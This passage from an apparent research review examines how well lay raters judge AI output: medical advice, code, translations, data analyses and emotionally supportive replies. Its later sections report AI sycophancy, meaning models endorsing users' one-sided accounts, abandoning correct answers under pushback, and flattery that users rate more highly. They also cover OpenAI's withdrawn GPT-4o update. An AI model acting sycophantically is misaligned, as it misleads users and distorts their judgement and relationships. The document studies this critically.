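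This method catches people who click at random, but it could miss a worker who always chose "neither". Most of the texts in the project were "neither", so that worker would agree with the majority most of the time. The method could also flag a careful worker who noticed something the others had missed.

Some workers now pass the task to a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Participants counted as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or showed telltale copying and pasting. In the same five-minute survey, 8% of participants were suspected AI users on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

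The suspected AI users were also less careful. Only 67% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answered the same question correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, so these participants had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but about 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

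Other evidence suggests that the problem is common but varies widely by platform. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written ones. Some of the others may have received them without noticing. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, found that software had completed the whole survey without a person in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than either these agents or people's use of AI to improve their answers.

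That study has a conflict of interest, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports. Prolific paid for it and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. The flagged responses were also so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Capable AI agents would be harder to notice, since they can now pass nearly all the usual quality checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*.

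These studies concern surveys and written answers, not ratings of AI output. Workers may use AI less when choosing the better of two responses, because one click is quicker than pasting both into a chatbot. They may use it more if the developer also asks them to explain their choice. If a dozen workers consult the same chatbot, the twelve ratings the developer paid for will provide something closer to one independent rating, because they will agree closely and share any error the chatbot makes.

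Older results need care for the same reason. Allen and colleagues recruited their participants from Mechanical Turk in February 2020, before chatbots could do this work. A developer who repeated the study there today might be measuring chatbots' judgments rather than lay people's.

### Crowds compared with language models

Even attentive crowd workers may no longer be the best choice for tasks they can do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerned fiscal policy. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the texts using written instructions, as did 13 language models and 165 crowd workers who had passed attention checks. Each worker labelled 20 texts from one study, ten with the most agreement among the models and ten with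 the least.

Crowd workers disagreed more often about texts on which the models or the three authors disagreed. Two randomly drawn crowd labels for the same text differed 24% of the time for the texts on which the models agreed most, and 38% of the time for those on which the models agreed least. Disagreement among crowd workers can therefore point to an unclear text or unclear instructions.

But in 11 of the 14 studies, the models agreed with the authors more than the crowd did. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The average was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd. Both figures are low partly because half the texts were chosen for being contested.

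This result does not show that models are more accurate than crowds. The study compared both with the labels of three people who often disagreed with each other and were not specialists in every topic. A language model also helped draft the instructions, which might have made them easier for other models to follow. Most importantly, the study compared coders one at a time. Taking the majority label raised agreement by about 0.08 for the authors and 0.07 for the models, and combining the labels of the 11 or so crowd workers on each task might also have brought them closer to the authors' labels. Allen and colleagues' results suggest that this could make a large difference.

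*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own choices, made a similar comparison using AI output. For this test, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. The model o3's scores agreed more closely with the workers' average (alpha 0.58) than individual workers' scores did with the average of the others (alpha 0.32). When the researchers looked at cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3.

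If a developer needs a large number of simple labels, lay people must therefore now be able to provide them and also add something that a cheaper model would not. They clearly do add something when the developer wants to know their own reaction, such as whether they find a joke funny or a reply rude. A model can predict that reaction, but someone has to check the prediction against real people's reactions.

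Lay evaluators can also serve as an independent check. Language models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes, so a model that rates another model's answers could approve errors they share. People are less likely to make those particular mistakes, although they make others. This benefit disappears if evaluators let a chatbot choose for them.

Better instructions may help crowds, but the evidence comes from only one task. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of the 14 studies with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The new instructions made the workers more consistent with one another, and the chance that two crowd labels would differ fell from 42% to 29%. Agreement with the authors rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance with 20 texts, so it is uncertain whether the workers also became more accurate.

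## Which errors do they miss for lack of specialist knowledge or time?

Lay evaluators can judge whether a headline sounds angry, but they may not recognise an error in medical advice or a translated contract even when it is in front of them. The task features predict that they will miss most errors of this kind. Researchers have tested this in medicine, data analysis, translation, programming and long factual texts. Many of the tests used models several generations old, whose errors were probably easier to spot.

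### Medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT‑3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). The researchers classed answers that got at least 10 of the 12 possible points as high accuracy and the rest, 44% of the answers, as low accuracy.

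About 300 people then took part in three experiments. Each person saw ten questions with one answer each, drawn at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their guesses were correct about half the time, and they were as confident in the wrong guesses as in the correct ones. In another, 96 people judged the answers without being told the source.

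| Answer from | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been acceptable. One "yes" and three "maybes" add up to 9 points, so an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician had rejected it. A lay reader who accepts such an answer has not clearly made a mistake. The false approval rate was therefore 87%, and the detection rate 13%, only if every low-accuracy answer was wrong.

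The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors' answers were often terse or garbled (one began "2 difficulties with: this question") and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. Other physicians, who weren't told the source of the answers, saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. The gap of 8 percentage points between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers is therefore more informative, and it suggests that lay readers noticed only a little of the difference physicians saw between those two groups.

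### When readers reject wrong advice

A more recent study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It surveyed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, in August 2025. Everyone read the same 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about five common complaints. For each complaint, an AI tool wrote two accurate replies and one inaccurate reply. The table shows how participants responded to the statement "I think the advice is accurate" after reading the inaccurate replies.

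| Inaccurate reply about | Disagreed | Neutral | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Rash | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Child with a high fever | 71% | 11% | 17% |

On average, participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate replies and accepted 23%. They accepted 75% of the accurate replies and rejected 14%.

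Familiarity with the subject may explain the difference between the two studies. Most adults have had heartburn or looked after someone with a fever, and have often heard which symptoms need a doctor. Few have had any practice judging answers to some of the HealthTap questions, such as whether cannabis interacts with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker, or whether lung surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. But other HealthTap questions were about problems as ordinary as a baby's cough, so the two sets overlap.

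Another explanation is that the errors in the newer study were cruder. GPT‑3's mistakes were unintended, whereas Denecke and Gabarron asked for wrong replies. In their study, 77% of participants rejected a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because "Heartburn is never dangerous", but only 42% rejected one that suggested a headache was "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, participants rejected the wrong reply about heartburn most often, and the wrong replies about chest pain and headache tied for least often. These results don't support very well their suggestion that people spot bad advice more easily when the danger is well known, as with chest pain or a child's fever, than with a rash or heartburn.

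Several other explanations are possible, and the data allow a rough test of each.

- **The rating scale.** Shekar's participants had to answer yes or no, while the newer survey allowed a neutral answer. But even if every neutral answer had been an acceptance, participants would have accepted only 42% of the wrong replies, compared with 87% in the older study.
- **Knowing that the source was an AI.** Shekar's third experiment told participants, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. These labels had little effect on most of the ratings, so this probably explains little of the gap.
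- **More experience with chatbots.** People may have grown more sceptical since the older study. Within the newer survey, however, people who had used a chatbot for medical advice did not trust the replies significantly less than people who had not.
- **Seeing better replies to the same complaint.** Participants in the newer survey could notice that two replies contradicted each other. This may have helped, but they also saw two accurate replies about chest pain, and fewer than half rejected the wrong one.

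The most likely explanations are therefore the familiarity of the complaints and the crudeness of the errors, but the two studies don't separate their effects. A better test would put plausible errors into advice on familiar complaints. It would also need a more reliable judgement of which replies are accurate, because Denecke and Gabarron classified the replies themselves, without a clinician.

The survey also counts against the earlier prediction that people would accept confident advice on common symptoms. Participants rejected the three confident wrong replies more often than the two tentative ones. The researchers did not vary tone and content separately, so this might be because the confident replies contained the cruder errors.

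### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

People who consult a chatbot about their health have to judge its suggestions during the conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested how well they do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being the patient. Some used one of three models (GPT‑4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

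When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so compared with the people using models. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

Users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message described only part of the problem. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it.

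This second loss is close to a failure of rating. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Their judgement was therefore very little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The comparison is imperfect, because users may have forgotten a suggestion without rejecting it, or added a condition of their own.

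Two people sent a model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous type of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A user who didn't know that these symptoms can indicate a haemorrhage could mistake the headache for a migraine and find the second answer sensible. Out of relief, they might give a thumbs-up to advice that could have killed the patient.

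### An error that looks like a good result

In data analysis, a serious mistake can make the results look better. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study of 20 professionals at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that uses data on activity such as meetings and email to predict which employees will leave a company. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a fairly recent model, helped them.

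The data, as the instructions stated, did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in for this information, which data scientists call a label. This made it easy to commit label leakage, an error in which the information used to make a prediction already contains the answer.

Suppose the agent labels employees as leavers if they work long hours in the evening and attend few meetings, then trains a model to predict that label from evening work and meetings. The model's predictions match the labels almost perfectly because it only has to learn the agent's own rule. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the task in a single prompt, it typically made this mistake and reported an accuracy of 90% or more, which is no evidence that the model can predict who will really leave.

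Fifteen of the 20 participants submitted a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) with a trained model. Eleven of these notebooks contained label leakage, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. Four of those 11 people counted as experts by their own ratings of their experience and skill. Only two participants noticed the leakage or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

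The fault was visible in the sense used earlier, because the notebook contained both the rule for the label and the list of inputs. To find it, a reader had to compare the two, or know that near-perfect predictions of human behaviour are suspicious. Most people take high accuracy as a sign of good work, which is normally useful but here made the error harder to notice. Two participants asked the AI to check its own work and produced complete notebooks, but neither learned of the leakage in their model.

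Time pressure also mattered. The company had given real job applicants several days for this task, but participants had 30 minutes. Those who understood their analysis well finished on average 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly.

### Claims that need checking against evidence

Ma and colleagues also asked the participants to review a plan and a finished notebook for another analysis, this time without using AI. The analysis looked at how employees used an AI assistant at work, and the researchers had planted eight defects in it.

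| Planted defect | How a reader could find it | Found by (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used the assistant | Read the text | 14 |
| Measures use of the assistant in only one way | Read the text | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | Read the text | 12 |
| Presents correlations in an unsuitable bar chart | Read the text | 8 |
| Draws a conclusion from any correlation above 0.3 | Read the text | 5 |
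| Uses a chart axis that makes tiny differences look large | Check the chart against the numbers | 3 |
| Describes steps that the code does not carry out | Check the text against the code | 0 |
| Never states that the analysis found no relationship | Check the text against the results | 0 |

On average, participants found 51% of the defects they could notice by reading and 5% of those that required checking one part of the notebook against another. The comparison is slightly unfair because defects of the first kind appeared in both the plan and the notebook, so participants had two chances to find them. If we count only what they found in the notebook, the figures are 28% and 5%. The sample is small and participants may have noticed problems they didn't write down, but the difference is large.

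All 20 professionals missed the last defect in the table, which is especially relevant to ratings. The correlations between using the assistant and time spent in meetings or on email were about −0.005, so there was practically no relationship. The text explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but didn't mention that neither had occurred, though each sentence was reasonable on its own.

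People without technical training have similar difficulties. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development eight analyses of a television company's sales, written by the model Llama 3.1. The participants read a plain-language account of each method and its results, without the code. A note warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants still did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

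Participants needed no technical knowledge to notice several of these flaws. When asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In an analysis of sudden peaks in sales, the AI ignored holidays, and most participants missed this. They knew that holidays matter a great deal in marketing but did not think to apply that knowledge. Virk and Liu report that participants were better at noticing wrong statements than at noticing omissions, which fits the earlier prediction.

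The participants also criticised things the AI had done correctly. One complained that it should have used more of the data for testing a model than for training it, although using most of the data for training is normal practice. A rating based on this complaint would penalise correct work. Some of the flaws on the researchers' list were matters of judgement, such as which extra factors an analyst should have included, so the true detection rate is uncertain.

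### Translation

WMT, a yearly research conference that compares translation systems, relied for years partly on scores from crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, checked these scores for Chinese-to-English and English-to-German systems against the judgements of professional translators. The translators used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error and recording its type and severity.

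The crowd workers' scores correlated only weakly with the professionals' error marking and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic measures agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd did. The error marking also showed that human translations were much better than machine translations, while the crowd's scores showed no large gap. We would expect these results if crowd workers rewarded fluent sentences and overlooked changes in meaning.

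But a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use simpler rating methods, the translators' ratings did not show the large gap either. The professionals apparently missed or underweighted many errors until they had to go through the text and mark each one. A single overall score makes it easy, even for experts, to form an impression and stop reading closely.

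Later evaluations have kept the error marking but simplified it. In 2024, WMT adopted error span annotation for its main comparison of systems. Evaluators highlight the faulty words, mark each error as minor or major, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. They need less training than they would for MQM because they don't have to classify errors by type. They still have to know both languages well enough to notice when a fluent sentence means something different from the original.

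### Computer code

Most people can't read code, so studies of errors in code usually test programmers. Their results give a rough upper limit for lay people, who would presumably do worse if they saw only the code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 people who could read Python code, about two-thirds of them professional developers. The participants judged assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition the program's result must meet and report an error if it doesn't. GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4, both now old models, had written the assertions.

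Each participant judged ten assertions, usually taking about two minutes per assertion. They accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, which supports the prediction that evaluators are too lenient. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The averages hide large differences between items. One program was supposed to list the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the faulty assertion required two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion realised that it was wrong. To find the error, they had to think of testing it with a repeated number. For a program that dealt with matching brackets, 82% spotted the wrong assertion, but only 18% recognised the correct one as correct.

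A panel that decides by majority vote could average a detection rate near 50% because it consistently catches about half of the errors and misses the rest.

Participants who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. More time may help people find errors, or people who already suspect an error may take longer to confirm it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers described their thinking aloud, and they mostly used counterexamples to confirm doubts they already had. Someone who doesn't suspect an error would probably not use extra time to look for a counterexample.

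Plain-language explanations from an AI did not improve participants' accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were more confident than with no explanation, but no more accurate. This is a serious problem for lay evaluators, because an explanation may be the only part of the output they can read.

### Long factual texts

In a long answer, an evaluator may be able to check any one claim but not all of them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT‑4o mini write two answers, mostly about five sentences long, to each of 100 factual questions. They changed one to three facts, such as names, numbers or dates, in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Three non-expert evaluators compared every pair.

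The evaluators called 18% of the comparisons a tie. In the rest, they preferred the more accurate answer 77% of the time, which is much better than guessing. Of all their ratings, therefore, about 63% would have rewarded the more accurate answer and 19% the one with planted errors.

The comparison was probably easier than many real ones. Both answers came from the same model, so they differed little in style and evaluators were less likely to be distracted by better writing. The answers could also contradict each other, which helped careful readers see which facts to check. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa had eight storeys in one answer and nine in the other.

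Even GPT‑4o, a model from 2024, could match the human evaluators on planted factual errors. When simply told to pick the better text, it chose the more accurate answer 63% of the time, or 81% when it could also check facts through web searches. With more detailed instructions but no web search, it scored 78%.

### Would more time be enough?

Evaluators may miss errors because they lack knowledge, time or both. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists, who had the knowledge but little time for each of the many claims they had to check in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the relevant field and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They checked 40 claims per report, and the researchers hid some claims with known answers among them.

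The specialists classified only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. About four-fifths of the claims were unsupported, so the specialists would have scored higher by rejecting all of them, and they must have accepted many unsupported ones. According to Huang and colleagues, checking a single claim can take hours because the evidence may be spread over several papers. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing evidence and arguments from AI systems. This suggests that the effort of finding the evidence had limited them more than difficulty understanding it.

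Some claims also have no clear answer. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts judge whether claims in AI news reporting were factually supported. Their agreement was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39), and the researchers asked their most senior experts to settle the disputes. Planting errors avoids most such disputes, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

GPQA, a test published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, covers the opposite case, in which people have plenty of time but little specialist knowledge. It contains 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant subject answered 65% correctly. Highly educated people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options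 would have given 25%.

GPQA asks people to choose the right answer from four options, which is similar to a lay evaluator's task of judging an existing answer. The results suggest that, on questions like these, extra time and a search engine can't replace years of training. Time and search should help more with a wrong date in a text about Pisa, because a non-specialist who looks it up can understand what they find.

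AI systems have since overtaken both specialists and non-specialists on GPQA. GPT‑4 answered 39% of the questions correctly in the original study. By the end of 2025, the best models were scoring above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that specialists had answered correctly and most non-specialists had not. If a model now gets one of these questions wrong, a lay evaluator has little chance of noticing, and the model's record of mostly correct answers gives them good reason to approve the wrong one.

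## What do users' ratings miss when the effects come later?

A chemist can immediately reject a wrong answer to a chemistry question, but no specialist can be as sure about advice to leave a job. A user who gives that advice a thumbs-up can report that the conversation was pleasant and seemed useful, but advice that turns out badly may have seemed just as useful at the time.

Researchers rarely follow users long enough to see the consequences. They usually check replies for content that could plausibly do harm later, or ask people right after a conversation what they intend to do.

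### Comfort that takes the user's side

People who are upset usually tell a chatbot only their own side of the story. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. They had GPT‑5.6 reply to each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist.

They then measured three behaviours. Soothing means comforting the user, for example by calling their feelings understandable. Reframing means offering another way to see the situation or gently questioning the user's moral judgement. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's explanation of events or their moral judgement of other people, or intensifying the user's emotion.

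Friend-style and therapist-style replies both soothed more than replies written without instructions. But friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less, while therapist-style replies did the reverse. Friend-style replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist-style replies. They often agreed in calm language, so an evaluator watching for heated words would have missed it.

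Chi and colleagues worry about endorsement partly because of research on co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly go over a problem together. This provides real support, but it can also keep them focused on their distress and make it worse.

To test whether ordinary people notice endorsement, the researchers recruited 94 American adults through Prolific to judge 90 of the replies, three for each of 30 posts. Each participant read one post and its three replies in random order, marked which behaviours each reply contained, and scored its helpfulness from 0 to 4. About three people judged each reply. Two clinically trained annotators independently coded 60 of the same replies, and the researchers used the cases on which both agreed as the reference.

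| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Detected by lay majority when present | Correctly marked absent by lay majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 60% | 86% |

(Expert agreement is a weighted kappa, which has the same 0 and 1 points as Krippendorff's alpha.)

Lay majorities detected 18 of the 30 endorsements that both experts had marked. The lay raters had a list of behaviours to look for, so a user who only clicks a thumbs-up would presumably notice fewer. Lay majorities also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none. Perhaps some raters took a sentence that sided with the user as comfort.

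Average helpfulness scores were almost the same for every style, at 2.87 for friend-style replies, 2.78 for therapist-style replies and 2.73 for replies without instructions. This similarity is weaker evidence than the missed endorsements. Suppose raters took half a point off every reply that agreed with the user's explanation of events. If friend-style replies agreed 13 percentage points more often than therapist-style ones, their average would fall by only about 0.07 relative to the therapist-style average. A study of this size could not detect such a small drop.

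The detection rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 30 confirmed cases, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, so their judgements are a less reliable reference here than for soothing. The count includes only cases that both experts marked, which are probably the clearer ones, and lay people might miss more of the doubtful ones.

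Chi and colleagues also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone later. They accept that endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. Their participants read strangers' posts, and people who are upset about their own lives may be worse than those participants at noticing that a reply has accepted their account without question.

These results fit the earlier prediction that lay evaluators would judge comforting replies with medium accuracy and tend to overlook endorsement. They are also some evidence against the simpler theory that lay people judge badly only when a subject is technical. But the experts often disagreed about endorsement too, so it may be hard for anyone to judge.

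People can recognise a sycophantic chatbot when the sycophancy is strong and someone asks them about it. Sycophancy here includes flattery and any excessive agreement, not only agreement with a false belief. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' sycophancy ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. Users who click a thumbs-up usually don't see such a clear contrast, and nobody asks them directly about sycophancy.

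### Do people rate agreement more highly?

Failing to notice an AI's endorsement matters more if the endorsement affects the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on these effects, with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. For some participants the AI endorsed what they had done, and for others it disapproved.

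People whose AI agreed with them rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict.

Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones. Participants often described the agreeing AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They rated the same advice lower when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

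Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared an agreeing AI with a disapproving one and had no neutral AI, so they can't show which of the two changed people's minds. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeing AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. So part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving AI making people more willing to apologise.

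This would not make the ratings more reliable. In the imagined conflicts, most Reddit users who had judged the original stories thought the participant's character was in the wrong. If they were right, the disapproving AI gave the better advice but received the lower rating. In the real conflicts, nobody outside the conversation knew who was at fault, so it is less clear which advice was better.

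Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few studies that lasted longer than a single conversation. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either talked about personal matters every other day with an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. After each conversation, people with the agreeing AI reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and they found the conversation more helpful.

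Over the three weeks, however, people with the agreeing AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, and a typical person in the agreeing group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The agreeing group did not spend less time with other people. Their lower satisfaction seemed to come from feeling almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. Someone who saw only the ratings after each conversation would have concluded that the agreeing AI was better for its users.

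Ibrahim and colleagues then had 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeing AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

### Accuracy, tone and approval

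An accurate chatbot may get lower ratings because it disagrees or because it sounds cold. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT‑5.4‑mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued against the model's answers.

| Version of the model | Correct after repeated pressure |
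|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

All four were about equally accurate on ordinary questions without this pressure. A rating of a short, friendly exchange might therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave when a user insists on something false.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users much of the time.

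Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the AI's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one experiment. Agreement raised quality ratings whether the AI wrote warmly or like a machine, and tone made no significant difference to those ratings. So tone is unlikely to explain the whole preference for agreement, though it could explain part of the difference Naveed and Fain found.

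In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted emails, received comments from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. The final emails, graded by another language model, did not differ detectably in quality across the versions, including those that had received lower ratings. The task may have been too easy for better comments to matter, and the two experiments used different participants. Together, they show that approval can differ without a detectable difference in results, but not that anyone knowingly preferred wrong answers.

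Ratings from ordinary use also suggest that people sometimes like conversations that carry risks. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from Claude users. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, meaning to leave them less in control of their own beliefs or decisions, had a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than conversations in general. The figures cover only people who chose to click, and the potential for harm does not mean that harm followed.

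### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 combined the extra reward from users' clicks with other changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the reward based on clicks scores the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. If training uses a weighted average, the flattering reply gets the higher score once the clicks have more than a third of the weight. The clicks could still help detect other faults, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

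Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The expert testers didn't explicitly identify it either, since some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company therefore had only a few people's impressions to weigh against users' measured approval, and it later said that launching was "the wrong call".

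The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals, including user reports, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users' reactions had helped cause the problem, but they also helped expose it. This may be because the wider release brought in more varied conversations, or because critics looked for the fault once others had pointed it out.

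OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction can have the same weakness as immediate feedback. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who used the agreeing AI felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, even though they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI. Asking users later helps only if they have learned something about the consequences by then.

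In its later account, OpenAI offered a more direct remedy by committing to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when user tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These changes let other evidence override users' approval, although the company still has to decide which behaviour counts as a problem.

### Feeling faster and being faster

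Users can also misjudge a benefit after the work is finished. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, yet they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster (METR, 2026).

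The developers knew when they had finished each task and could see the code they had produced, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, people who trust a useless cold remedy don't see how quickly they would have recovered without it. A thumbs-up after the task would have recorded the developers' mistaken impression.

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed. METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

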